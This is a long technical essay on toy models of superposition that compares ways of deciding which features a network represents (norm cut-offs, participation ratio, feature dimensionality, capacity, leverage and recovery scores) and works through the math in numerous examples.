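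| Rule | Norms 1, 0.6, 0.05 | Norms 1, 0.49, 0.05 | Six at 1, four at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of at least 0.71 (half the value returned) | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Norm above 1/2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Squared norm of at least 0.1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Norm of at least 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Frobenius count | 4.73 | 4.49 | 6 |
| Participation ratio | 5.25 | 4.90 | 6 |

In the original network, a threshold of 1/2 gives a count of 6 represented features because the two middle features count in full, although the network recovers only 36% of each one's value. A threshold of 0.01 gives 10 because it also counts the four weakest features, for which the network recovers 0.25% of the value.

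In the Frobenius count, each feature contributes its gain. The four long vectors add 4, the two middle ones add 0.36 each and the four short ones add 0.01 between them, for a total of 4.73. The participation ratio is the square of this total, 22.37, divided by the sum of the fourth powers of the norms, 4.26, which gives 5.25. It is higher than the Frobenius count because it compares the features with each other instead of with a norm of one, and six of them are roughly similar in size. Setting the four short vectors to zero would only lower the ratio to 5.23.

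When the middle norms fall from 0.6 to 0.49, the number of features above the 1/2 cutoff drops by two. The Frobenius count falls by 0.24 and the participation ratio by 0.35. These two measures change gradually, but neither shows which features the network represents. A Frobenius count of 4.73 could come from four features with norms near 1 and some with small norms, or from many features with middling norms.

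All the rules agree in the last column, where each norm is exactly 1 or 0. For them to agree, the represented features must have norms near 1 and the other features must have norms below the lowest cut-off. The rules can disagree even when the norms form two clear groups. If half of 10,000 features have a norm of 1 and the rest have a norm of 0.05, the cut at 1/2 gives 5,000, the Frobenius count about 5,013 and the participation ratio 5,025, but the cut at 0.01 gives 10,000 (own calculation).

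### Bal's two-step rule

Bal does not begin with the norm. He first sorts features by their feature dimensionality D_i, the share of one hidden dimension that a feature has to itself. Elhage and colleagues define it as

D_i = s_i² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is again the unit vector along W_i, and the sum now includes feature i itself. A feature with its own dimension has D_i = 1, each member of an antipodal pair has 1/2, and a dropped feature has 0.

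Bal calls a feature dedicated if its D_i is above 0.9 and superposed if it is between 0.1 and 0.9. If D_i is below 0.1, he checks the squared norm. He counts the feature as dropped if the squared norm is also below 0.1, and otherwise as "diffusely shared", meaning that it overlaps slightly with many others. In his network with 160 features in 20 dimensions, every feature had a D_i of about 0.08. The network reconstructed its input well and the average squared norm was 1.40, so using D_i alone would have wrongly counted every feature as dropped.

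The second step is needed partly because of his formula. As printed, it uses W_i where Elhage and colleagues use the unit vector Ŵ_i, so it gives their value divided by the squared norm. For features with a squared norm of 1.40, the original formula gives 0.11 instead of 0.08. That is just above his line, so these features would count as superposed without a further check (own calculation).

The error is much larger for very short vectors. In Bal's example, a feature has a norm of about a millionth and is next to two perpendicular unit vectors. His formula gives it a D_i of 1, while the original formula gives almost zero. Because he checks the norm only when D_i is below 0.1, he would misclassify this feature as dedicated.

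He reports that all 160 features in 20 dimensions are dedicated when the data is dense. But the original dimensionalities can't add up to more than the number of hidden dimensions, a bound that *The Signs Were Always There* also uses, so at most 22 features could have a D_i above 0.9 (own calculation). Checking the norm before the dimensionality would keep vanishing features out of the dedicated group, but the bound holds only for the original formula.

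### When a cut-off is safe

Theory does not yet provide a better line. Shi and colleagues note that the boundaries between the ReLU model's regimes have been measured but not yet derived. The place to start is therefore a plot of all the norms. Guo and colleagues, for example, define the critical width as the smallest width at which the distribution of norms has a single peak, which requires no threshold. A logarithmic axis helps if the cut-off is as low as 0.01, because norms of 0.001 and 0.05 look almost the same on a linear one.

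If the plot shows a wide empty gap, any cut-off inside it gives the same count, and the two ends of the gap are more informative than the chosen cut-off. The ten-feature network has two such gaps. Any cut-off between 0.05 and 0.6 gives a count of 6, and any cut-off between 0.6 and 1 gives a count of 4. The choice between these counts depends on whether a feature that comes back at 36% of its value is good enough for the purpose.

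The network must also have finished training, because rare features take longer to learn. Bal trained networks with 20 features in 20 dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own. After 1,500 steps, his classification put about 8% of features in superposition at S = 0.95 and about 82% at S = 0.99. After 8,000 steps, every feature had a dedicated dimension. A plot made before training finishes can therefore show groups that later disappear.

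Repeating the count at other cut-offs matters most when comparing two networks, because the choice of cut-off can reverse the result. Suppose network A has five features with a norm of 1 and five with a norm of 0, while network B has four with a norm of 1, four with a norm of 0.4 and two with a norm of 0. A represents more features at a cut-off of 1/2 (5 against 4), but B represents more at a cut-off of 0.01 (8 against 5). The Frobenius count is higher for A, at 5 against 4.64, while the participation ratio is higher for B, at 5.25 against 5 (own calculation). A claim that a training method makes networks represent fewer features should therefore hold at several cut-offs.

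Sometimes there is no gap between large and small norms, as when Guo and colleagues made firing probabilities extremely uneven. If the norms of 100 features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a cut at a norm of 1/2 gives 50 represented features, a cut at a squared norm of 0.1 gives 68, and a cut at a norm of 0.01 gives 99. The Frobenius count is about 33 and the participation ratio about 56 (own calculation), and none of these numbers describes a real division in the network.

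A weight penalty can also turn a cut-off on the norm into a cut-off on frequency. For the isolated feature in the earlier calculation with λ = 0.01, the norm reaches 0.01 when the firing probability is just over 0.015, and 1/2 when it is 0.02. Features with firing probabilities between these values count as represented if the cut-off is 0.01 but not if it is 1/2, although nothing special happens to the network in this range. A plot of norm against firing probability is more useful here than a count of represented features.

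## Does a larger norm mean a better-represented feature?

A larger norm does not reliably mean a better-represented feature. Up to a norm of about one, a longer embedding vector usually means the network reproduces more of the feature's value, because the squared norm is the gain. But norms can exceed one. In Bal's network with 160 features, the average squared norm is 1.40, which corresponds to a norm of about 1.18. Without a bias, the output for a feature with that gain would be 40% too large. Vectors this long only make sense if something else reduces the output, and in the toy model the bias does this.

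### How a negative bias lengthens vectors

When two embedding vectors point partly in the same direction, the false signals between them are positive, so the ReLU alone does not remove them. A negative bias removes small false signals but also reduces the true signal, and a longer vector makes up for the reduction.

A feature that is active alone with value x comes back as s²x + b, as long as this is positive. For a value of 1 to come back as 1, the squared norm must be

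s² = 1 − b

With a bias of −0.2, for example, the norm must be about 1.10 for an input of 1 to come back as 1 (own calculation). The correction is exact only at that value, because the gain multiplies the input while the bias subtracts a fixed amount, so an input of 0.5 comes back as 0.4.

The regular pentagon, with five features in two dimensions, shows how large this effect can be. Neighbouring vectors are 72° apart, and the cosine of this angle is 0.309. If every vector has norm s and one feature is active at 1, each of its two neighbours receives a false signal of 0.309s². The other two features receive negative signals, which the ReLU removes. To cancel the false signals completely, the bias must be −0.309s². The active feature's output is then s²(1 − 0.309), which equals 1 when s² is 1.447. This gives a norm of 1.20 and a bias of −0.447.

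This choice works well for fully active features and badly for weaker ones. The network outputs 0.28 for an input of 0.5, and zero for any input below 0.31. Training has to balance these errors against the false signals.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives an exact formula for the loss in the limit of very sparse data, where each input has exactly one active feature. The best balance follows from this formula, which the table applies to four versions of the pentagon (own calculation). The last column gives the error per feature as a share of the error from dropping the feature.

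| Pentagon | Norm | Bias | 1 comes back as | 0.5 comes back as | False signal at each neighbour | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 19% |
| Norm fixed at one, best bias | 1 | −0.13 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 8% |
| Neighbours silenced | 1.20 | −0.45 | 1 | 0.28 | 0 | 10% |
| Lowest loss | 1.17 | −0.28 | 1.09 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 5% |

The longest vectors in the table give slightly more error than vectors of length one with a small bias. The best solution lets through some false signal at the neighbours and returns the strongest inputs slightly too large, in exchange for losing less of the weak ones. An isolated feature can have even less error with a shorter vector. In the earlier weight-penalty example, a feature with its own dimension and a norm of 0.92 had only about 2% of its squared error left (own calculation).

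### The formula in the original paper

Elhage and colleagues also explain the pentagon's long vectors by the bias. They write that networks set a slightly negative bias to cut off noise and compensate by setting the weights to

‖W_i‖ = 1 / (1 − b_i)

The formula needs two corrections. First, a negative b_i makes the right-hand side smaller than one, the opposite of what the paper describes. The sign is correct only if b_i is the positive amount the network subtracts. The paper uses this convention elsewhere, where it writes the model as ReLU(WᵀWx − b), but its original definition adds the bias.

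Second, the formula should give the squared norm. For the pentagon with silenced neighbours, a positive b_i of 0.447 would give a norm of 1.81 instead of 1.20. The formula is correct if it gives the squared norm and b_i is the fraction of the gain that the bias removes. Here that fraction is 0.309, and 1/(1 − 0.309) = 1.447, which is 1.20 squared. If b_i is instead the bias itself, as in the original definition, the correct relation for a fully active feature is s_i² = 1 − b_i (own calculation).

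Even with a bias as small as −0.05, the mistake roughly doubles the norm's distance from one. The correct norm is about 1.025, while the printed formula with its sign corrected gives about 1.053 (own calculation).

Their interpretation doesn't depend on the exact formula. They write that the vectors' distance from the unit circle mainly reflects the amount of positive interference. On this reading, a norm above one suggests crowding.

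### Longer vectors in more crowded networks

The loss formula lets us check this with more features in the same plane. Chen and colleagues prove that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero. The table gives the best norm and bias for four of these polygons, again with one active feature per input (own calculation from their formula).

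| Features in the plane | Norm | Bias | Inputs below this come back as zero | 0.5 comes back as | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 5 | 1.17 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 5% |
| 6 | 1.32 | −0.62 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 14% |
| 8 | 1.55 | −1.29 | 0.54 | 0 | 35% |

Here the norm ranks the features in the reverse order of how well the network represents them. With four features, the vectors form two antipodal pairs at right angles, so there is no positive interference and the network reconstructs every feature exactly. With eight features, neighbouring vectors overlap so much that the network needs a very negative bias, which makes it output zero for more than half of the range of possible inputs. These eight features have the longest vectors and the largest errors.

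The same thing can happen within a single network during training. Suppose a network has six features and two dimensions. It can keep four features as a square and drop two, keep five as a pentagon and drop one, or keep all six as a hexagon. If dropping one feature counts as an error of 1, the total error is 2 for the square, 1.24 for the pentagon and 0.87 for the hexagon (own calculation). Chen and colleagues found that training tends to move from higher-loss polygons to lower-loss ones, with sudden drops in loss between them. If a network moves from the pentagon to the hexagon, the embeddings of its original five features grow from 1.17 to 1.32 in length, while the errors on those features nearly triple. The total error still falls because the network no longer drops the sixth feature.

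A bias can also cancel a feature's output entirely. Chen and colleagues prove that the arrangement with four features has further critical points where a feature's negative bias is larger in size than its squared norm. For example, a feature could have a norm of 1.2 and a bias of −1.5. Its output can't exceed zero, because even a fully active feature produces only 1.44 − 1.5 = −0.06. The norm would pass every cut-off in use, but the network would never return the feature's value. Since the gradient is zero, plain gradient descent would not correct this.

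### Norms in large networks

Bias compensation also works when many features are active at once. Guo and colleagues derive it for networks in which the interference at each output is small and behaves like random noise. The best bias is negative and proportional to the typical size of the noise, and so is the amount by which the norm exceeds one. Combining their two expressions gives

s ≈ 1 + v̄|b| / (2(v̄² + σ_v²))

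where v̄ and σ_v² are again the mean and variance of an active feature's value. For values uniform between 0 and 2, the norm exceeds one by 3/8 of the size of the bias (own calculation). This is less than the half that would be needed to return a value of 1 exactly, because the network also has to avoid overshooting on larger values.

In these networks, better reconstruction goes with shorter vectors. As long as the network represents all features and has far fewer dimensions than features, the typical noise falls in proportion to 1/√m. Quadrupling the network's width therefore halves the norms' distance from one and cuts the loss to about a quarter (own calculation). Someone comparing the two networks by norm alone could wrongly conclude that the narrower one represents its features better.

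### Are the vectors of frequent features longer?

So far, the features within each network have been equally frequent. When their frequencies differ, the more frequent ones matter more to the loss, so we might expect them to be better represented. Two studies support this expectation, but they find opposite relations between frequency and norm.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* reports two groups of feature norms in networks with negative weight decay, one slightly below 1 and one above it, even though every feature passes the cutoff of 1/2. The group above 1 contains the most frequent features. Liu, Liu and Gore draw their line between strongly and weakly represented features at 1 because few norms lie there.

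The distinction between strongly and weakly represented features is based on overlap as well as length. Among the strongly represented features, the average squared overlap between unit vectors is close to the theoretical minimum, which is about 1/m when there are many more vectors than dimensions. The weakly represented features overlap more, and in some networks their average squared overlap is close to one and hardly falls as the width grows. The proposed interpretation is that the network places frequent features at nearly right angles to one another and packs rare ones together in the remaining space.

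The number of strongly represented features grows roughly as m²/2, until it includes all features. This matches the maximum number of vectors in m dimensions that can all have the same absolute overlap with each other, which is m(m + 1)/2. With 1,000 features, a network with 10 dimensions would represent about 50 strongly, and a network with 45 or more could represent all 1,000 strongly (own calculation). In an appendix, Liu, Liu and Gore call the division into two groups oversimplified and suggest that the space a feature occupies may decrease continuously with its frequency.

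Guo and colleagues found the opposite relation. They trained networks with 10,000 features, of which about 10 were active at a time, and made the firing probability of the i-th most frequent feature proportional to i^−0.2. The most frequent feature was therefore about six times as frequent as the rarest (own calculation). In networks that represented all features, more frequent features had shorter vectors and less negative biases. These features also occupied a larger share of the hidden space and received less interference.

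Bias compensation explains how a feature's space affects its bias and length. A feature with more space receives less noise, so it needs a less negative bias and a smaller increase in length to make up for that bias. In the pentagon, Elhage and colleagues made one feature more frequent and saw the other four move away from it, which gave it more space.

Guo and colleagues also tested this explanation by starting with equally frequent features and calculating how the best norm, bias and share of space respond to a small change in one feature's frequency. For every setting they tried, the calculated effects had the same direction as those in the trained networks. The calculation overestimated the size of the effects, which is not surprising, because it assumes small differences in frequency and the most frequent feature in the experiment was about five times as frequent as the average.

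The relation between norm and frequency reverses if dropped features are included, because narrow networks tend to drop the rarer ones. A single correlation over all features would mix this effect with the opposite one among the represented features.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

The two studies share two researchers and use the same basic model, but they differ in several ways at once.

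| | Liu, Liu and Gore | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Norms of frequent features | Above 1, longer than those of rare features | Shorter than those of other represented features |
| Training algorithm | AdamW with a term that pulls norms towards one | Adam without weight decay |
| Firing probability at rank i | Proportional to i^−ε, with ε from 0 to 2 | Proportional to i^−0.2 |
| Active features per input, on average | 1 | 10 |
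| Number of features | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Hidden dimensions | 10 to 100 | 1,000 in the main example |

The term that pulls norms towards one is a plausible cause. It probably keeps the norms of very rare features near one, while the loss could lengthen the vectors of frequent features to compensate for their biases. The longer vectors would then be partly a product of the training method.

The frequencies could also be responsible. At ε = 1, the most frequent of 1,000 features is a thousand times as frequent as the rarest, a far larger difference than in the experiment by Guo and colleagues. Giving rare features their own space then reduces the loss only a little, and lengthening their vectors would increase their interference with the frequent ones. The number of active features could matter too, because with one active feature on average, interference comes from a few collisions rather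 than the sum of many small signals.

No known study shows which of these differences is responsible. Guo and colleagues cite the earlier work but do not discuss the opposite trend in the norms. One could test this directly by retraining their networks with the term that pulls norms towards one, changing nothing else, and then varying the frequencies and the number of active features separately.

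Until then, the overlaps between vectors are a better guide than the norms for ranking the features a network represents. Frequent features have smaller overlaps in both studies, even though their norms are larger in one study and smaller in the other. In the toy model, one can also directly measure each feature's reconstruction error, which reflects the combined effect of the norm, the bias and the interference.

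## Can a feature have a large norm and still be unrecoverable?

Yes. The norm measures how strongly the network writes a feature into the hidden vector, but a decoder's ability to recover the feature also depends on which other features share its direction and how often they are active at the same time.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours, and assigns red, green and blue to the three vectors of the triangle arrangement. A dark red with the values (1/3, 0, 0) then has the same hidden vector as a salmon pink with the values (1, 2/3, 2/3), so no decoder can tell them apart, even though all three vectors have a norm of exactly one. If no colour contains more than two of the three components, each hidden vector belongs to only one colour, and the same three vectors are enough to identify the colour.

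### Two features on one direction

Features that often occur together can end up sharing a single direction. Elhage and colleagues trained toy models on six features in three pairs. The two features in a pair were always active together, but their values were independent. When the data was very sparse, the six feature vectors formed a hexagon, with the vectors in each pair side by side. As the data became denser, the vectors in each pair gradually merged.

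Elhage and colleagues describe how a network represents correlated features depending on how much room it has. With enough room, it gives them perpendicular vectors. With less, it places their vectors close together. If there is room for only one of two correlated features a and b, it stores their principal component, (a + b)/√2, and loses the difference between them.

In the smallest case, two such features share one hidden dimension, each with weight 1/√2. The hidden value is (x_1 + x_2)/√2, and with zero bias both outputs are (x_1 + x_2)/2, the average of the two inputs. The inputs (1, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.6) both give the output (0.6, 0.6). A different decoder would not help, because the hidden value depends only on the sum, and the best guess for each feature is half of that sum.

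Merging is still the best of the obvious options. For values uniform between 0 and 1, merging gives a loss of p/12. Dropping one feature gives p/3 − p²/4, which is larger for any p below 1. An antipodal pair gives p/3, because the two features always occur together and so always interfere (own calculation).

Both features have a norm of 0.71, so both pass a cut-off of 1/2. The Frobenius count of 1 is the better description, since the network stores one number. The gain of 0.5 for each feature is also misleading, because when both features have the value 1, each output is the sum of 0.5 from each feature, which is 1.

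### Twenty dense features in five dimensions

The norm test has a different problem when features are dense and equally important. Suppose there are n = 20 features, all active in every input, and m = 5 dimensions. In the earlier experiment of this size, training favored keeping the top five features because the features differed in importance, but with equal importances it favors no particular five.

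Suppose the rows of W are five perpendicular unit vectors. Then WᵀW projects the 20-dimensional input onto five directions and removes the other fifteen. The bias can restore the mean of the removed part, so the error is the variance along those fifteen directions. The features are independent and each has variance 1/12, so the variance is 1/12 in every direction and the total error is 15/12 = 1.25 for any choice of five directions (own calculation). This is exact for the linear model and very nearly true with the ReLU, because the outputs average 0.5 and rarely fall below zero.

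As in the earlier example with 400 features, some of these equally good solutions store single features, and others store mixtures spread evenly over all of them. The squared norms always add up to 5, so they average 0.25, which puts a typical norm right at the cut-off of 1/2. If training settled on five random directions, most norms would lie between about 0.35 and 0.62, and on average nine of the twenty would be above 1/2 (own calculation). Another training run would put a different set of features above the cut-off, with the same loss. Elimadi's cut-off of 0.01 would almost always count all twenty as represented.

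None of these sets is the set of represented features, because the network has stored mixtures.

In this arrangement, a feature's squared norm equals the share of its variance that the best linear decoder can recover (own calculation). For a feature with a norm of 0.5, that share is 25%. The norms are therefore still useful for measuring how much of a feature can be recovered, but it is a mistake to turn them into a yes-or-no answer about whether the network represents it.

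### How much of a dimension does a feature have to itself?

The two cases suggest measuring a feature's overlap with the others as well as its length. Feature dimensionality, defined earlier, combines the two:

D_i = s_i² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

The table applies the formula to the cases so far (own calculation).

| Arrangement | Norm of the feature | Denominator | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension of its own | 1 | 1 | 1 |
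| Antipodal pair | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Two features merged on one direction | 0.71 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Feature at (0.5, 0.5) beside (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.71 | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| Twenty dense features spread evenly over five dimensions | 0.5 | 1 | 1/4 |

Elhage and colleagues plotted this value for each feature in their networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions. The values cluster at fractions that match simple shapes: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an antipodal pair, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism. Dropped features have a value of zero. The features appear to form small groups, each with its own shape and its own part of the hidden space.

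Feature dimensionality also ranks the polygons from the previous section correctly. For k features evenly spaced in a plane, it is 2/k regardless of the norm they share. It falls from 1/2 for four features to 1/4 for eight, while the reconstruction error rises from 0% to 35% and the norm from 1 to 1.55 (own calculation).

The formula does not distinguish the antipodal pair from the merged pair, though, because squaring the overlaps removes their sign. The ReLU can separate the antipodal features whenever only one is active, but it can never separate the merged ones. The formula also does not depend on the data, so it gives the same value whether the two features collide in every input or in one of a thousand.

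### Capacity and what it adds to the norm

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of a feature as

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

This capacity is the same quantity as D_i, since its numerator is s_i⁴ and dividing the numerator and denominator by s_i² gives the formula for D_i. Scherlis and colleagues add only a rule that a vector of length zero, for which the formula is undefined, has zero capacity. They also prove the bound used earlier, that the total capacity over all features cannot exceed the number of hidden dimensions.

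For uncorrelated features with equal variance, this version of capacity is the squared correlation between a feature and its own raw output, (WᵀWx)_i, before any bias or ReLU. A capacity of 1/2 then means that the raw output accounts for half of the feature's variance. This interpretation does not apply to the merged features, because they are correlated.

A network's final output can reconstruct sparse features much better than one would expect from their capacity. Each feature in an antipodal pair has a capacity of 1/2, but the network reconstructs it almost perfectly if the two are rarely active together.

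Scherlis and colleagues also show how norm and capacity affect the loss separately. Their network has a different task from the toy model. Instead of copying its input, it must compute a single number, Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the weight of feature i in the answer. They scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1. Writing g_i for the gain s_i² and k for the average of x_i⁴, which is large for rare features, their loss becomes

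L = (k − 1) Σ_i (g_i − v_i)² + 2 Σ_i g_i² (1/C_i − 1)

The first part is zero when every gain has the right size. The second part is the interference, which grows with the gain and shrinks as the capacity increases. For a feature with a gain of 1, the interference is 2 at a capacity of 1/2 and 18 at a capacity of 1/10 (own calculation). Two features with identical norms can therefore have very different amounts of interference.

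In some networks, the norm does indicate capacity. Scherlis and colleagues study matrices that use all the available capacity and prove that their features always fall into blocks, with vectors in different blocks perpendicular to each other. Within a block, capacity is proportional to the squared norm, so longer vectors have more capacity. The ratio of capacity to squared norm can differ between blocks, so norms from different blocks are hard to compare. For example, a toy model might store five features as a pentagon in two dimensions and two more as an antipodal pair in a third dimension. With the best norms for very sparse data, the pentagon's vectors are longer than the pair's (1.17 against 1), but each has less capacity (2/5 against 1/2) (own calculation).

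### The leverage score

Guo and colleagues use a related measure, the leverage score, for their networks with 10,000 features. They take the vectors of all represented features, scale each one to length one and collect them in a matrix Ŵ. The leverage of feature i is

ℓ_i = Ŵ_iᵀ (ŴŴᵀ)⁻¹ Ŵ_i

Leverage measures how hard it is to build a feature's vector out of the others. If we write Ŵ_i as a weighted sum of the other unit vectors, q is the smallest possible sum of the squared weights. The leverage is q/(1 + q), or 1 if the other vectors cannot produce Ŵ_i at all (own calculation). In an antipodal pair, each vector is −1 times the other, so q = 1 and the leverage is 1/2. In the triangle, each vector is minus the sum of the other two, so q = 2 and the leverage is 2/3.

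If the vectors of the represented features span the hidden space, their leverages sum to exactly m, the number of hidden dimensions, so each leverage can be read as the number of dimensions a feature takes up. Guo and colleagues show that in large networks with many more features than dimensions, the squared overlaps of feature i with all the others sum to about 1/ℓ_i, where ℓ_i is the feature's leverage. The variance of the interference at the feature's output is proportional to this sum, so halving the leverage roughly doubles the variance.

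Scaling the vectors to length one removes the norm from the measure, so a dropped feature with a tiny leftover vector could have the same leverage as a well-represented one. Guo and colleagues prevent this by setting the leverage of unrepresented features to zero, which means they must apply the norm test before using the leverage score.

They also write that leverage is an upper bound on feature dimensionality. With rescaled vectors, the bound can fail if the original norms differ. For vectors at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), the first feature has a leverage of 0.75 but a feature dimensionality of 0.8. With the original vectors, its leverage is 0.83 and the bound holds (own calculation). The difference matters little in networks like those of Guo and colleagues, where represented features have similar norms.

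Low leverage does not make a feature unrecoverable either. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) gives an example with three unit vectors in a plane, approximately (1, 0), (−0.57, 0.82) and (−0.43, 0.91). The last two are less than 10° apart, and the third feature has leverage of only 5/9. If each feature is either off or fully on, the second coordinate of the hidden vector is at least 0.91 when the third feature is on and at most 0.82 when it is off. A threshold between these values therefore detects the feature in every possible input (own calculation).

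### Can a negligible vector have a dimension to itself?

Bal argues that feature dimensionality, D_i, cannot detect whether a feature's norm is negligible. His example is the vector discussed earlier, (10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶), beside two perpendicular unit vectors. It gets a D_i of 1 only because his formula omits the unit vector Ŵ_i.

Without it, the denominator shrinks along with the vector, so the ratio stays at 1. In the original formula, the two long vectors each have a projection of 0.71 onto the third feature's direction, the squares of these projections add up to 1, and D_i is 2 × 10⁻¹² (own calculation).

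The two main automated tests of Bal's code could not have revealed the difference between the formulas. They use perpendicular unit vectors and an antipodal pair of unit vectors, and both formulas give the same result when the norm is one.

The different formula also explains why Bal found only dedicated features in dense data, a result that the bound on total dimensionality rules out. With dense data, WᵀW is a projection, as in the example with twenty features. The denominator in Bal's version then equals s_i², so the formula gives exactly 1 for every feature. The original formula gives averages of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for his networks with 40, 80 and 160 features in 20 dimensions (own calculation). His table of dedicated features therefore doesn't show that dense networks keep features separate.

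Feature dimensionality does have the weakness Bal describes, but in a different case. If a tiny vector is perpendicular to all the others, no other vector projects onto its direction, so the numerator and denominator are both s_i² and D_i is 1 however short the vector is. For example, features at (1, 0) and (0, 10⁻⁶) both have a D_i of 1. Similarly, shrinking all the vectors in a network by the same factor leaves every D_i unchanged.

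A tiny vector can be perpendicular to all the others only if they leave a direction unused. This might happen early in training, or when strong weight decay removes more features than necessary. If the other features fill the whole hidden space, at least one of them has a nonzero projection onto the short vector's direction. If their squared projections onto each direction add up to at least 1, a feature with a norm of 0.1 has a D_i of at most 0.01 (own calculation). Scherlis and colleagues likewise note that a feature whose vector is close to zero has a capacity close to zero in practice.

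Checking the norms was still useful for Bal, who concluded from them that his network with 160 features in 20 dimensions at S = 0.99 had not dropped them all. The reconstruction loss supports his conclusion. The loss would have been 0.53 if the network had dropped every feature and returned only averages, and 0.46 if it had stored 20 features perfectly and dropped the rest (own calculations). The measured loss was only 0.136, though this still leaves about a quarter of the variance unexplained. The large norms correctly show that the network has not dropped these features, but they suggest that it returns them more accurately than it does.

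### Defining representation by recovery

An alternative is to call a feature represented only if a decoder can read it back accurately enough. Shi and colleagues measure accuracy by the share of a feature's variance that the decoder recovers:

R_i² = 1 − E[(x_i − x̂_i)²] / Var[x_i]

Here x̂_i is the decoder's estimate of x_i, and E is the average over the data. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, a score of 0 means the decoder does no better than always guessing the feature's average, and a negative score means it does worse.

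They then fix a tolerance ε and define superposition by two conditions that don't involve the norm, both taken from earlier work by Prieto and colleagues. Each feature in the chosen set must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must reach a score of at least 1 − ε for all of them.

The antipodal pair shows why the decoder matters. Shi and colleagues take two independent features that are either 0 or 1, with weights 1 and −1. The ReLU decoder is wrong only when both features are active, and its score is

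R_i² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

The ReLU decoder scores 0.99 at p = 0.01 and zero at p = 1/2, while the best linear decoder scores 1/2 at every p. With a tolerance of 10%, rare features in this arrangement count as recoverable by the ReLU decoder but not by any linear one. Shi and colleagues call this non-linear superposition. A linear probe, the usual tool for checking whether activations contain some property, could therefore miss a feature that the network recovers almost perfectly.

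At p = 1/2, with the norms still 1, the comparison reverses. The linear decoder recovers half the variance and the ReLU decoder recovers none.

The table compares the measures for several networks (own calculation). The recovery scores are for each network's own output, with values uniform between 0 and 1, except in the last row, where the score comes from Bal's measured loss.

| Case | Norm | D_i | Variance recovered |
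|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension of its own | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Antipodal pair, p = 0.01 | 1 | 1/2 | 99% |
| Antipodal pair, p = 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 | 60% |
| Antipodal pair, p = 0.8 | 1 | 1/2 | 0% |
| Merged pair, p = 0.01 | 0.71 | 1/2 | 87% |
| Twenty dense features spread over five dimensions | 0.5 | 1/4 | 25% |
| Bal's network, 160 features in 20 dimensions | 1.18 | 0.11 | 74% |

Neither the norm nor D_i predicts the last column. Features with a norm of 1 and a D_i of 1/2 range from fully recoverable to unrecoverable, depending only on how often they are active.

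Training limits how often the worst cases occur. As calculated earlier for two equally important features, an antipodal pair is worth keeping only if p is below about 0.57, and at that value the network still recovers half of each feature's variance. The row with p = 0.8 would therefore describe a network trained on sparse data and then given denser data. Its norms would not change, but its outputs would be useless. So a norm near one is better evidence of recovery on data like the training data than on other data.

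The merged pair scores high even though the network cannot distinguish the two features' values. The network always represents whether the pair is active, and for rare features this accounts for most of the variance. Both features count as recovered with a tolerance of 20%, but neither does with 10%. If we measure the variance only over inputs in which the pair is active, the score drops to 50% (own calculation). For telling the two features apart, the better target is the difference x_1 − x_2, which the network does not recover at all.

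Shi and colleagues also define the packing degree, which is the largest number of features that satisfy both conditions, divided by the number of hidden dimensions. For the antipodal pair with rare features, the packing degree is 2 if any decoder is allowed, but 0 if the decoder must be linear and the tolerance is below 50%.

The packing degree measures superposition and should not replace a count of represented features. A network that stores five features in five separate dimensions recovers all five, but its packing degree is zero because none of them overlap (own calculation). We would count represented features using only the recovery condition.

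### Recovering which features are active

Ivanitskiy and colleagues use a simpler standard of recovery. Their features are either 0 or 1, and the network succeeds if its output is positive for exactly the active features. The size of the output doesn't matter. This lets them prove when a given matrix W can succeed.

Suppose that at most k features are active at once. The network must keep output i at zero when other features are active, even if they are the k features with the largest positive overlaps with feature i. It must also produce a positive output when feature i is active together with the k − 1 features that reduce its signal most. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a suitable bias exists exactly when every feature satisfies

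(sum of its k largest positive overlaps) + (sum of the sizes of its k − 1 largest negative overlaps) < s_i²

An overlap is the dot product of two embedding vectors. If a feature has fewer than k positive overlaps, the sum includes only those it has, and the same applies to negative overlaps. For the feature to be recoverable, the interference has to stay below the squared norm. A large norm raises this limit but doesn't guarantee that the interference stays under it.

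The condition reproduces the earlier examples (own calculation):

| Arrangement | Norms | Largest number of active features |
|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Triangle | 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Third feature at (0.5, 0.5) beside (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1, 1, 0.71 | 0 |
| Merged pair | 0.71, 0.71 | 0 |

A zero means that the network fails for some input with just one active feature. The condition covers every input with up to k active features, including inputs that do not occur in the data. It is therefore stricter than necessary for the merged pair, whose features are never active alone.

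Lengthening one feature's vector can also make another feature unrecoverable. Take two features with norms of 1.2 and 0.8 and an angle of 45° between them. The shorter one's output receives a false signal of 0.68 when only the longer one is active, but a true signal of just 0.64 when only the shorter one is active. Any bias that removes the false signal therefore also removes the true one (own calculation). The shorter feature's norm of 0.8 passes every cut-off in use, but the toy network cannot detect the feature without false alarms. A decoder with separate reading weights could detect it, because the two vectors point in different directions.

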